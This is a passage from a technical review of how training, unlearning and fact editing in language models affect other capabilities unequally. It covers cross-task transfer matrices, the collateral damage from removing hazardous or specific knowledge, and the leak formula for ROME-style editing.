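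Still, the main effects recurred across models. Training on definitions raised scores on multi-hop questions by 4.4 to 5.8 points, and training on critiques lowered them by 9.3 to 11.6, at all five Qwen3 sizes (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) and on Mistral-24B. Corresponding entries in the Qwen3-32B and Mistral-24B maps correlated at 0.88. The map generalized less well to a corpus of cancer-immunotherapy abstracts, where 9 pairs were directional and none had clearly opposite signs. That corpus had only a tenth as many test questions, so asymmetry was harder to detect.

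The order of the training examples also matters. When Siboni and Rostami trained Qwen3-4B on a block of definitions and a block of critiques, its multi-hop accuracy was 9.55 points higher if the definitions came last, even though the examples were the same. They had predicted that finishing with the more helpful source would be better, but this held for only one of the five source pairs in their main test. Order also changes the outcome when developers apply reinforcement learning to one subject after another.

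### Donors and recipients

Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025), in *Donors and Recipients*, compared each fine-tuned model with the original. They used nine models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families. The tests were ARC-Challenge (science questions), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and Global-MMLU (academic subjects), each in eleven languages. They trained each model on one test in one language at a time, using at most 300 examples, then measured its scores on all 44 combinations of test and language. They repeated every run with three random seeds.

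Scores on combinations outside the training data rose by 0.89 points on average. Dymkiewicz and colleagues count a drop of at least one point as harm, and the table shows how often this happened.

| Difference between training and test | Mean change, points | Cases with any gain, % | Cases of harm, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same test, different language | +1.25 | 66.4 | 7.1 |
| Different test, same language | +0.81 | 56.9 | 11.4 |
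| Different test and language | +0.78 | 57.7 | 9.5 |

One point is only four questions on a 400-question test, so some of these cases may be noise, even after averaging three runs.

The next table gives the mean change when models were trained on one test and then evaluated on a different test in the same language. Rows are the training tests and columns are the evaluation tests.

| Trained on | Global-MMLU | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA | ARC-Challenge |
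|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global-MMLU | – | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.14 |
| HellaSwag | +2.55 | – | −0.15 | +0.36 |
| TruthfulQA | +2.71 | +1.24 | – | −0.43 |
| ARC-Challenge | +3.09 | +0.24 | −0.01 | – |

Training on any other test raised Global-MMLU scores by about 2.5 to 3 points, but training on Global-MMLU barely improved scores on the others. Dymkiewicz and colleagues suggest that models use knowledge and reasoning patterns learned from other tests when they answer Global-MMLU questions. Models can't learn much academic knowledge from a few hundred questions, though, so practice at answering exam questions may account for part of the gain.

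Training on TruthfulQA raised scores on the other three tests by 1.17 points on average, while training on the others lowered its score by 0.10, which made it the strongest donor and the most fragile recipient in the paper's terms. But ARC-Challenge was almost as strong a donor, at 1.11 points, and training on TruthfulQA caused the largest average loss in the table, on ARC-Challenge. TruthfulQA was also the only test for which training covered the whole text of the question and answer instead of the answer alone, so the model may have received more training on it. Nor was TruthfulQA fragile when the model was trained on it in other languages, which raised its score by 3.91 points on average and harmed it in only 0.1% of cases. In that comparison, Global-MMLU was the most fragile, with harm in 21.5% of cases.

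The changes depended more on the target than on the source. Dymkiewicz and colleagues divided the variance in the changes among the model, the source, the target and a remainder. The target accounted for 41% overall, the source for 10% and the model for 9%. The target's share was 75% when only the language differed and 49% when only the test differed. The remainder, 40% overall, combines noise with effects specific to particular source-target pairs.

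Training in one language could help another more than the reverse, even when neither was harmed on average. Training in Portuguese raised Spanish scores by 2.99 points, while training in Spanish raised Portuguese scores by 1.50. Spanish gained more than any other language from training in the others, and this general difference between Spanish and Portuguese accounts for about 1.1 points of the 1.5-point gap. Languages with similar syntax tended to help each other more, but similarity doesn't explain which language in a pair benefits more.

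### Code and mathematics

In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) report an apparently clear example of one-way transfer. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.2 3B with LoRA on 10,000 examples from one dataset at a time. Training on Magicoder, a set of programming problems, raised the model's accuracy on the school mathematics test GSM8K from 9.78% to 19.18%. Training on MetaMath, a set of mathematics problems, lowered its accuracy on held-out Magicoder problems from 21.55% to 20.50%.

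The gain is large, but the loss is not good evidence that mathematics training harms coding. The loss is about 21 questions out of 2,000, which is within sampling error, and Krishna and colleagues report no repeat runs. They also had a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, mark each response right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer, instead of executing the code. The larger model could have rejected working programs that solved the problem in another way.

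How much each dataset improved its own subject doesn't explain the asymmetry. Training on MetaMath raised GSM8K accuracy by 35 points, whereas training on Magicoder raised accuracy on its own held-out problems by only 8. Yet only the MetaMath training failed to improve the other subject.

GSM8K scores change more easily than Magicoder scores. GSM8K accuracy rose after training on six of the eight datasets other than MetaMath, including customer reviews from the Indian retailer Flipkart, which added 4.81 points. The Magicoder score stayed between 20.5% and 22.5% whichever of the other eight datasets the model trained on. Code still improved GSM8K the most of the eight, with about twice the effect of the reviews, so GSM8K's responsiveness doesn't fully explain the result. Krishna and colleagues suggest that answer length is part of the reason, since Magicoder answers are closer in length to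 GSM8K answers than Goat answers are. Goat, a dataset of short arithmetic problems, added only 3.64 points.

Other experiments differ on whether training on code helps or harms mathematics. In *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025), reinforcement learning on code improved mathematics, and reinforcement learning on mathematics improved coding. *Where Should LoRA Go?* (2026) reports that training on code lowered Qwen3.5-0.8B's score on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, by 11.3 to 21.9 points, depending on which components the adapters modified. The effect on another small model, Falcon-H1-0.5B, ranged from a gain of 0.8 points to a loss of 2.3. General conversation data also lowered the Qwen model's score, by up to 16 points, so its mathematical ability seems to have been fragile in general. The starting score also limits how much a model can lose. Llama 3.2 3B began at under 10%,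 so it could not have lost 11 points.

Some of the largest losses that Krishna and colleagues found probably reflect changes in which answers the model gives. Training on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, cut accuracy on the Flipkart reviews from 63.55% to 5.85%. About 4.9% of those reviews are neutral, so a model that answered "neutral" nearly every time would score about as badly. A model that had forgotten how to recognise a positive review would not normally score so far below chance on a three-way choice.

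### General and pair-specific asymmetry

The effects of training between two skills can look lopsided because one skill improves with any training, just as they can because one is easily damaged. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this in *When Domains Interact*, where they trained Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning on one subject at a time. Training on science, logic or puzzles raised mathematics accuracy by 18 to 24 points, while training on mathematics raised accuracy in the other three by only 4 to 9 points. They suggest that the model had seen a lot of mathematics before this training, and that reinforcement learning in any subject helped it use that knowledge.

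One can compare the studies by fitting the additive model of general effects to the differences between A→B and B→A in each matrix. Even if the differences were random, the model would account for about 50% of the squared differences with four capabilities and 25% with eight. The table shows this calculation for the published matrices.

| Experiment | Share that general differences fit | Share expected for random differences |
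|---|---|---|
| Dymkiewicz and colleagues, four tests in the same language | 95% | 50% |
| Yang and colleagues, four subjects | 92% | 50% |
| Siboni and Rostami, eight task types on Qwen3-32B | 20% | 25% |

General differences therefore account for nearly all the asymmetry between tests in *Donors and Recipients*, mostly because of Global-MMLU. Without that test, they account for only about 40% of the remaining asymmetry. In the transfer map, they account for no more of the asymmetry than expected by chance.

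The comparison isn't quite fair, because centring had already removed each target's average response from the map. The averages needed to restore it are available for definitions, causal explanations, multi-hop questions and critiques. For those four types, general differences fit about 70% of the uncentred asymmetry, against 50% by chance. This is more than in the centred map, but a substantial part remains unexplained.

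Multi-hop questions don't fit a general ranking of sources. They were the best source for causal explanations, but the worst for critiques and the second worst for definitions, so their negative effect on definitions can't be due to their being a poor source for everything. The sizes of the differences don't fit a general ranking either. Multi-hop questions helped causal explanations 8.16 points more than the reverse, and definitions helped multi-hop questions 6.51 points more than the reverse. If these differences were additive, definitions would help causal explanations 14.67 points more than the reverse, but the measured gap is only 4.73.

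Some differences that the ranking doesn't explain can come from how skills are measured rather than from a special relationship between them. Scores on the matching task were close to the maximum, and no source changed them by more than 0.3 points, while the matching task's effect on causal explanations was −2.72. That pair counts as directional largely because the matching score could hardly change. Percentage gains can create a similar problem. In *DataProphet*, Qi, He and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model on 14 datasets in turn. Spatial-reasoning data improved its score on document questions by 15.9% of the starting score, while document data improved spatial reasoning by 26.1%. The same gain in points is a larger percentage when the starting score is lower, so these figures alone don't establish which direction was stronger.

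### Average gains and directed harm

In the matrix from Dymkiewicz and colleagues, the mean effect of training on a different test was +0.81 points, mostly because of gains on Global-MMLU. The three effects on that test made up 86% of the total, and the other nine averaged +0.15. Each of the twelve effects is an average over nine models and eleven languages, which hides losses in particular cases. No average in the matrix is lower than −0.43, yet 11.4% of the individual cases met the threshold for harm.

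Stronger adaptation can increase both the average gain and the frequency of harm. In a smaller test on three models, Dymkiewicz and colleagues raised the rank of the LoRA adapters from 8 to 128. The average gain rose from 0.49 to 0.92 points, but the share of cases with harm rose from 3.8% to 18.8%. Most of the increase in average gain came by rank 32, where the harm rate was 7.7%.

A harmful source can also cancel the benefit of helpful ones. Qwen3-32B answered 20% of multi-hop questions correctly before training, and only 22% after training on an equal mixture of the other seven task types. When Siboni and Rostami dropped critiques and both kinds of multiple choice, accuracy reached 34% with the same number of examples. But choosing a mixture for one target lowered accuracy on the other tasks, by an average of 2.4 points relative to the equal mixture across the eight cases where they dropped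 at least one source.

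## What else is lost when a capability is removed?

Removing a capability often does the most damage to harmless knowledge close to the target and to skills that many tasks share, while some other subjects are almost unaffected. Most experiments remove one capability and test several others, so they show that the damage is uneven, but not whether removing one capability harms another more than the reverse. One exception removes three hazardous subjects in turn and tests all three each time.

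### Biology, cybersecurity and chemistry

Das and Roy ran this test with LOCUS, their method for limiting an update to selected components and directions. LOCUS finds the components that carry the target knowledge, then compares the signals that hazardous prompts and matched harmless prompts produce there. It suppresses the directions in which those signals differ, except those that general text also uses. A further 100 training steps weaken what is left. Das and Roy applied LOCUS separately to the biology, cybersecurity and chemistry questions in WMDP. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly, averaged over three runs.

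| Model | Subject removed | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 64.8 | 61.7 | 59.9 |
| | Biology | 37.8 | 61.2 | 59.3 |
| | Cybersecurity | 64.1 | 39.9 | 59.1 |
| | Chemistry | 64.3 | 61.0 | 38.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | None | 60.9 | 58.1 | 57.2 |
| | Biology | 39.0 | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| | Cybersecurity | 60.3 | 40.6 | 56.5 |
| | Chemistry | 60.5 | 57.8 | 40.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | None | 58.6 | 56.3 | 55.1 |
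| | Biology | 39.8 | 55.8 | 54.6 |
| | Cybersecurity | 58.1 | 41.4 | 54.4 |
| | Chemistry | 58.2 | 55.9 | 40.8 |

Each removal lowered accuracy on its own subject by 14 to 27 points and on the other two by less than 1. The next table compares the two directions for each pair. The last two columns adjust for the size of each removal by giving the points lost on the other member of the pair for every 10 points lost on the target.

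| A and B | Model | A→B, points lost | B→A, points lost | A→B, per 10 removed | B→A, per 10 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and cybersecurity | Qwen3-8B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| | Gemma-3-4B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| | Phi-4-mini | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Biology and chemistry | Qwen3-8B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| | Gemma-3-4B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| | Phi-4-mini | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
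| Cybersecurity and chemistry | Qwen3-8B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| | Gemma-3-4B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| | Phi-4-mini | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

None of these pairs is reliably asymmetric, with or without the correction. The largest raw difference between directions is 0.4 points, which is smaller than the standard deviation between runs for scores on the untargeted subjects (0.5 to 0.6 points). The test sets are also small. WMDP has 408 chemistry questions and Das and Roy kept a fifth of them for testing, so one question is worth about 1.2 points, more than the loss on any untargeted subject.

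The correction reverses the apparent direction between biology and chemistry in Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-mini, because LOCUS removed more biology than chemistry. After correction, removing cybersecurity damages the other subject more than removing that subject damages cybersecurity in all six comparisons. This is weak evidence because the comparisons share runs and baselines. If the pattern is real, it may only mean that cybersecurity is slightly harder to remove cleanly, whatever the other subject is.

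Dividing by dose is also a rough correction here, because general performance falls faster as more hazardous accuracy is removed. When LOCUS could change 1% of the weights in the selected components of Qwen3-8B, average accuracy on the three hazardous subjects fell by 21 points and the model kept 96.1% of its general performance. Allowing changes to 5% of the weights lowered hazardous accuracy by only another 2.4 points, but the model kept just 91.8% of its general performance.

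When one hazardous subject was removed, the models lost 4% to 5% of their average general performance, but only about 1% of their accuracy on the other two hazardous subjects. Das and Roy also found that the directions associated with each hazardous subject overlapped more with those of general text than with those of the other two.

LOCUS causes too little interference to allow much comparison. Gradient ascent did more damage to general performance, so a matrix for it might reveal asymmetries that LOCUS suppresses.

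### Arithmetic and language generation

The damage from removing a capability also depends on how widely the model uses it. In *SCALPEL*, Fu, Duan and Cai (2026) removed 24 capabilities, one at a time, from Llama-3.2-1B. For each, they trained a small LoRA adapter to make the model give a correct and an incorrect answer equal probability. A penalty kept the adapter's output small on general text.

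The table shows nine of the 24 removals. Before any removal, the model had a perplexity of 11.1 on ordinary text and averaged 49.7% on a separate set of questions covering all 24 capabilities.

| Capability removed | Its accuracy before, % | Its accuracy after, % | Perplexity after | Average score after, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100.0 | 0.0 | 11.1 | 51.6 |
| Translation | 82.5 | 57.5 | 11.1 | 51.3 |
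| Moral reasoning | 94.4 | 19.4 | 11.2 | 48.0 |
| Logical reasoning | 93.9 | 51.5 | 11.3 | 46.0 |
| Common-sense reasoning | 94.9 | 56.4 | 12.4 | 37.9 |
| Dialogue | 82.5 | 0.0 | 13.6 | 41.3 |
| Reading comprehension | 62.1 | 24.1 | 17.2 | 42.6 |
| Memory and context | 75.0 | 41.7 | 18.0 | 42.2 |
| Language generation | 100.0 | 77.8 | 50.6 | 41.5 |

Removing arithmetic lowered the arithmetic score from 100% to 0% without raising perplexity. Removing language generation lowered its score only to 77.8%, but raised perplexity from 11.1 to 50.6. Perplexity magnifies large changes, but the contrast is still there in the average loss, which rose by about 1.5 when language generation was removed, by 0.5 for memory and context, and not at all for arithmetic.

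The penalty on general text may explain this. The adapters have a rank of 2, so each one responds to only two directions in the signals entering a matrix. Ordinary prose contains few sums, so an adapter can disrupt arithmetic with almost no effect on prose. But all prose uses the skills involved in language generation, so an adapter that disrupts those skills must affect prose too. Fu and colleagues similarly attribute the damage to the broad, shared parts of the network that generation depends on.

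However, predicting text is much the same ability as generating it, so part of the rise is the intended effect of the removal. The average score is better evidence of harm to other skills. Removing common-sense reasoning lowered it by 11.8 points, compared with 8.2 for removing language generation. Smaller changes may be noise, since the average rose after eight of the 24 removals, by as much as 3.1 points.

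These results come close to comparing both directions. Removing arithmetic did not make the model worse at predicting ordinary text, but the average after removing language generation doesn't show what happened to arithmetic in particular. Fu and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the model preferred it to one incorrect alternative. A model that knew nothing would therefore score about 50%, so a score of 0% doesn't mean that the model had forgotten how to add.

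### Damage outside the subject

Training a model to forget one task can damage a dissimilar task more than closely related ones. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas reported such a case in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024). They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the correct answers to 21 multiple-choice tasks, with every question reduced to two options. Then they tried to make the model forget a task by training it on the same questions with randomly chosen answers. After this training on science questions, the model still answered other science questions accurately, but it began to give random answers to entailment questions, which ask whether one sentence follows from another.

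Training the model on random answers to a task did not always remove its ability to do that task. After training on random answers to ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, the model still scored 86% on new questions from the set. The same treatment reduced accuracy to 50%, the level of guessing, on two entailment tests, RTE and CB, but accuracy on another entailment test, MultiNLI, was still 79%.

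Across the 21 tasks, the damage depended mainly on which task Zhang, Choshen and Andreas tested, rather than which one they had tried to remove. Many tasks lost more accuracy when the model was trained on random answers to a different task than when it was trained on random answers to the same task. Common-sense tasks were hard to damage, and training on random answers to them did more damage to other tasks. Entailment and grammar tasks were easier to damage. Trying to remove a common-sense task could therefore damage entailment more than the reverse, even without any special relationship between the two, as in the additive model of general effects.

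Part of this difference may also come from the amount of training. Training on random answers lasted for 100 passes through the data, or until accuracy on the task's test questions fell below 50%. A resistant task could therefore receive more of this training than a fragile one, with more opportunity for damage to other tasks.

The model still had the underlying knowledge. Simple classifiers trained on its internal signals could tell correct answers from incorrect ones about as well after the random-answer training as before. The training may have changed how the model used that knowledge to choose between options, and entailment tests may have been more sensitive to that change than science tests. Even so, the result is evidence against assuming that removing a skill mostly harms skills on similar topics. A developer who removed a science skill and checked only other science questions would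 have missed the damage to entailment.

### Harmless neighbours

The most closely related knowledge is more clearly at risk when developers remove specific facts. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested this with DUSK, a benchmark of five documents describing 120 invented professors. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document also describes 12 who appear in no other. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on all five documents and then used nine methods to unlearn one document. The model should have kept the facts about the 60 shared professors, because the other four documents also contain them.

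| Model | Facts found only in the unlearned document | Facts shared by all five documents | Average on six general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 83.8 | 98.6 | 40.3 |
| Retrained without the document | 5.2 | 98.3 | 40.6 |
| After unlearning, range over nine methods | 24.3 to 55.1 | 33.5 to 74.0 | 35.8 to 40.3 |

The scores for facts measure how closely the model's wording matches the reference answer. Every method lost at least 24 points on the shared facts relative to the retrained model, but no more than 5 on the general benchmarks. The loss of shared facts is collateral damage even in the strict sense, because retraining without the document would have preserved them. The methods also left much of the target knowledge in place, so removing more of it would probably have caused more collateral damage.

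Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, varied how the neighbours resembled the target. They made Llama-3.2-3B unlearn facts about the 1986 Challenger disaster, using training data that included questions about related subjects but no other facts about the shuttle. They then tested six methods on several kinds of harmless question.

| Harmless questions | Example | Correct before, % | Correct after, %, range over six methods |
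|---|---|---|---|
| Other facts about the shuttle | The year of its first flight | 44 | 0 to 16 |
| Same form, unrelated subject | Usain Bolt's time in the 100 metres | 36 | 6 to 36 |
| Same word, different meaning | The depth of the Challenger Deep | 70 | 42 to 70 |
| General knowledge | The year of Julius Caesar's assassination | 86 | 64 to 88 |

With all six methods, the model lost most or all of the other facts about the shuttle. Some methods also damaged answers to questions that shared only a sentence pattern or a word with the target. RMU, for example, affected answers to questions containing "Challenger" with a capital letter, but not to those containing the ordinary word "challenger".

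Removing hazardous knowledge may also affect a model's answers to legitimate questions in the same field. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* uses 519 pairs of questions, one hazardous and one harmless. Its method blocks changes along the directions that the model uses for harmless questions. Afterwards, four models still answered more than 99% of the harmless questions.

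That figure measures how often a model answers instead of refusing, not how often its answers are correct. After one version of the intervention, Granite-4.2-3B answered 99.8% of the harmless questions, but its MMLU score had fallen from 52.4% to 32.3%. Its accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions fell about half as much, from 38.4% to 28.1%. The same version lowered Qwen3.5-4B's MMLU score by only about 1 point, but its accuracy on the hazardous questions also barely fell, from 49.3% to 48.0%. MMLU fell in every configuration that removed a substantial amount of hazardous knowledge. These tests therefore don't show that the method can remove hazardous knowledge and leave neighbouring knowledge intact.

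### Losses that standard benchmarks miss

A standard benchmark uses the same questions whatever a developer has removed, so it can miss damage outside the topics they cover. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko and colleagues, 2025) tests for this damage with one set of questions about knowledge related to the forget set and another about less related knowledge. To produce the second set, it uses reinforcement learning to train another language model to rewrite ordinary questions into ones that the unlearned model answers badly. A judge model gives no reward for an invalid question, 10 points for one that produces gibberish, and otherwise a score based on the quality of the answer.

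Ko and colleagues use the term "latent holes" for the losses this search finds. Their location depends on the model and the unlearning method, so adding a fixed list of questions to a benchmark would not reliably find them. The search can show that holes exist but not how often an ordinary user would meet one, because it is designed to find the model's worst answers. Each failure should also be checked against the original model, which may also have been unable to answer the question.

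*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports preliminary evidence of similar holes in models that process images as well as text. Its tests focus on text, so they don't show whether unlearning images of weapons would also harm recognition of tools or sports equipment.

Testing on retain-set questions can also hide damage. In the Challenger experiment, a method that combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set raised accuracy on the related questions used in training from 27.7% to 44.9%, but accuracy on new questions about the same range of subjects fell from 36.0% to 13.6%. The model had learned the answers it was trained on while losing other knowledge of those subjects.

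### Can better objectives protect the neighbours?

One reply to these findings is that they reflect crude objectives, and that a developer can make protecting other knowledge the priority. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem*, do this by changing how the forgetting and retention gradients combine. Let $g_F$ be the gradient of the forgetting objective and $g_R$ the gradient of the loss on the retain set. When their dot product is negative, the two conflict, and an existing rule called PCGrad removes the conflicting part:

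$$g_F' = g_F-\frac{g_F\cdot g_R}{\|g_R\|^2}\,g_R \qquad \text{if } g_F\cdot g_R<0 .$$

Xiao and colleagues adapted this rule and introduced a stricter one, SAGO, which checks the signs of the two gradients weight by weight. When they removed hazardous biology knowledge with a simple sum of the two gradients, the model kept 44.6% of its original MMLU performance. It kept 94.0% with PCGrad and 96.0% with SAGO, with comparable forgetting.

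The improvement is large, but the protection holds only for small steps and for knowledge that the retain set covers. The MMLU score is an average over 57 subjects, so it could also hide a large loss in one of them. The method needs extra computation for the separate gradients, and Xiao and colleagues tested it on only two benchmarks, WMDP and RWKU.

Peleg and colleagues tried to protect close neighbours directly by improving the training objective and the data. Their method, JensUn++, trains the model to refuse questions about the target, even when it has already begun to answer. On harmless questions, it keeps the model's output probabilities close to those of the original. It also rescales the forgetting gradient, which would otherwise dominate early in training. The new training data includes other facts about the target's main subject, as well as questions that share the target's wording.

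The next table shows the results after JensUn++ removed four topics in sequence: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. A target fact counts as known if the model's answer to any version of the question reveals it.

| Measure, % | Llama-3.2-3B before | Llama-3.2-3B after | Ministral-3-3B before | Ministral-3-3B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
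| Target facts still known | 95.0 | 3.0 | 88.0 | 3.0 |
| Closest neighbours | 44.0 | 38.7 | 38.7 | 29.3 |
| Related subjects included in training | 42.5 | 40.1 | 40.5 | 37.0 |
| More distant subjects left out of training | 57.2 | 54.6 | 58.8 | 53.0 |
| MMLU | 58.0 | 57.8 | 65.3 | 64.5 |

Across three models, accuracy on the closest neighbours fell by 2.7 to 9.4 points. This is a much smaller loss than in the earlier Challenger test, where the same method was trained on the narrower data and its objective alone did not protect the closest neighbours, on which accuracy fell from 44% to zero. Better data also helped an older method that combines gradient ascent with retain-set training. Average accuracy on harmless questions was 51.1% before this method removed the Challenger facts. Afterwards it was 45.2% with the better data and 23.8% without it.

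These experiments didn't protect all other knowledge. Ministral-3-3B lost 5.8 points on the more distant subjects that its training data omitted, even though its MMLU score fell by less than 1 point. The experiments also used small sets of historical and biographical facts, and a developer can list other facts about a space shuttle more easily than all the legitimate biology that draws on the same knowledge as a hazardous procedure. And because JensUn++ teaches the model to refuse, its success doesn't show that a developer could erase the target knowledge itself with as little loss of other knowledge.

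Both papers describe unlearning as asymmetric, but in a different sense from asymmetric interference, since neither compares A→B with B→A. Xiao and colleagues mean that retention matters more than forgetting. Peleg and colleagues mean that the facts to forget form a short list, while the knowledge to keep has no clear limit.

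## What does editing one fact do to related facts?

Editing one fact also changes others, mainly those whose subjects produce similar activations inside the model. For the best-known editing methods, a short formula gives the size of this change at the edited layer, and it shows that editing fact A usually affects fact B by a different amount than editing B affects A. An editing method shouldn't block all of these changes, because some related facts should change with the edit while others should stay the same.

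### How ROME writes a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for the parts of GPT-2 XL that matter most when it recalls a fact. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added noise to the subject's name, and restored the model's internal signals piece by piece. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. At the last token of the subject's name, restoring feed-forward signals in the middle layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention signals recovered only 1.6.

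They therefore treated the second matrix of a feed-forward layer, $W$, as a memory. Its input is a key $k$, a vector that encodes the subject, and its output is a value $v=Wk$, which carries facts about that subject. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes a fact in three steps:

1. Run the model on short texts that end in the subject's name, and average the layer's inputs at the last token to get the key $k$.
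2. Search for a new value $v^*$ that makes the model give the new answer. A penalty keeps its predictions after "[subject] is a" close to the original ones, to protect what else it knows about the subject.
3. Change $W$ so that $k$ produces $v^*$, with as little disturbance to other keys as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

$$\hat W=W+\frac{r\,k^\top C^{-1}}{k^\top C^{-1}k},\qquad r=v^*-Wk .$$

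Here $r$ is the written change, and $C$ is the covariance of the keys, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text. The added matrix is called "rank-one" because it is a column multiplied by a row.

### Why the leak is unequal

The new matrix also acts on every other key. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived the effect on a second fact with key $k'$. Multiplying the added matrix by $k'$ shows that its output changes by

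$$\frac{k^\top C^{-1}k'}{k^\top C^{-1}k}\;r .$$

The fraction in front of $r$ is the share of the written change that carries over to the second fact. Its numerator is the same whichever fact is edited, because $C$ is symmetric, but its denominator depends only on the edited fact's key.

Suppose that $C$ is the identity matrix, $k_1=(2,0)$ and $k_2=(1,1)$. The numerator is $2\times1+0\times1=2$ whichever fact the editor changes. For an edit at $k_1$, the denominator is 4, so half of the change leaks to $k_2$. For an edit at $k_2$, the denominator is 2, so all of the change leaks to $k_1$.

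The disturbance also depends on the size of the written change. If the edit at $k_1$ wrote a change twice as large as the edit at $k_2$, each would disturb the other fact by the same amount. The fractions already account for this size because they give the leak per unit of change at the edited key. They measure the change in the layer's output, not whether the model's answer changes.

Dividing one fraction by the other leaves

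$$\frac{\text{leak }1\to2}{\text{leak }2\to1}=\frac{k_2^\top C^{-1}k_2}{k_1^\top C^{-1}k_1},$$

which is the ratio of the two keys' squared lengths, after a correction for $C$. The fact with the shorter key always leaks the larger fraction. A single ranking of facts by key length therefore settles the direction for every pair, which makes this a general asymmetry rather than a pair-specific one. The similarity of two keys affects how much leaks, but not which direction is stronger.

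The correction for $C$ shrinks keys along directions that are common in the sample text, so a subject that appears often should tend to have a shorter corrected key. An edit to that subject would then leak a larger fraction to a rare subject than an edit to the rare subject would leak to it. This is inferred from the formula rather than measured.

Later methods keep the same basic asymmetry. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers, but for a single edit in one layer, its leak per unit of achieved change equals ROME's. AlphaEdit adds a projection matrix $P$ to MEMIT, which removes the update's effect on a large collection of keys from existing knowledge. Under the update rule given in *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025), the leak per unit of change from a first edit is $k^\top Pk'/k^\top Pk$. Swapping $k$ and $k'$ again leaves the numerator unchanged but can change the denominator.

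### Leaks in real models

Hu and colleagues calculated the leak fractions among 128 subjects in 11 models, giving an interference matrix for each layer's memory. Most fractions were close to zero, but a few were large. Larger models had fewer large fractions.

One of the largest fractions was between the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky. It was above 0.95 in the first layer of four models, and 1.00 in GPT-J. An edit there that changes Mayakovsky's native language to French also changes Bukovsky's. Hu and colleagues suggest that such pairs are closely related in meaning, since both men were native Russian speakers. A simpler explanation is that the names end the same way. The feed-forward part of GPT-J's first layer receives only the current token, so two names that end in the same token must have identical keys there. This would also explain why "Windows 8.1" and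 "Mac OS X 10.1" had a fraction of 1.00. Editors usually change later layers, where the key also reflects the words before the last token.

The keys for two facts about the same subject remain similar in later layers, because a key encodes the subject but not the question about it. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) reports a test in which MEMIT edited two facts in GPT-J. When the facts had the same subject, their keys had a cosine similarity near 1, and the first edit succeeded much less often than when the subjects were different. When keys are this similar, almost all of the change made for either fact also affects the other. Any asymmetry must then come from what each edit writes or from which edit comes last.

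Even when much of an edit carries over to a related fact, it doesn't help that fact unless the change is in the right direction. In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used ROME to edit English facts in Llama-3.1-8B and measured how much of each change reached the same fact in other languages. The fraction was 0.21 for German, 0.09 for Chinese, and under 0.03 for Hindi and Urdu. They then trained the model to represent the same subject more similarly across languages, which raised the fractions to between 0.52 and 0.86.

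This didn't reliably improve the edits. The share of Urdu prompts on which the new answer became more likely than the old one rose from 47% to 59%, but the German share fell from 73% to 61%. The change each language needed was still mostly at right angles to the change written for English. These success rates are only a rough guide, because the original edits succeeded on 51% of English prompts.

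The leak formula is exact for the edited layer, but later layers determine the model's final answer, so treating a layer as a memory may also miss part of how these edits affect answers. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) argues that ROME and MEMIT work by causing excess attention in the edited model. A sparse mask trained on a small set of edits could recover the original answers for other edited facts, so the edits had not erased the old knowledge.

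### Facts that should change and facts that should stay

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark that separates an edit's wanted effects on related facts from its unwanted ones. One example edit falsely adds Nicholas Carminowe as a sibling of the musician Prince.

| Category | What the test asks about | Should the edit affect it? |
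|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Nicholas Carminowe's siblings | Yes |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings | Yes |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | Yes |
| Subject aliasing | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson | Yes |
| Preservation | Whether Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | No |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother | No |

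Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits and questions the model had answered correctly beforehand. Even so, the editing methods averaged only 38% to 66% accuracy across the six categories. They did well on aliases but much worse on logical consequences, especially for popular subjects. When ROME edited GPT-J, accuracy on logical generalisation was 53.8% for randomly chosen facts and 5.5% for facts about popular subjects. Popular subjects have more facts connected to them, which may make it harder to update all the facts an edit affects.

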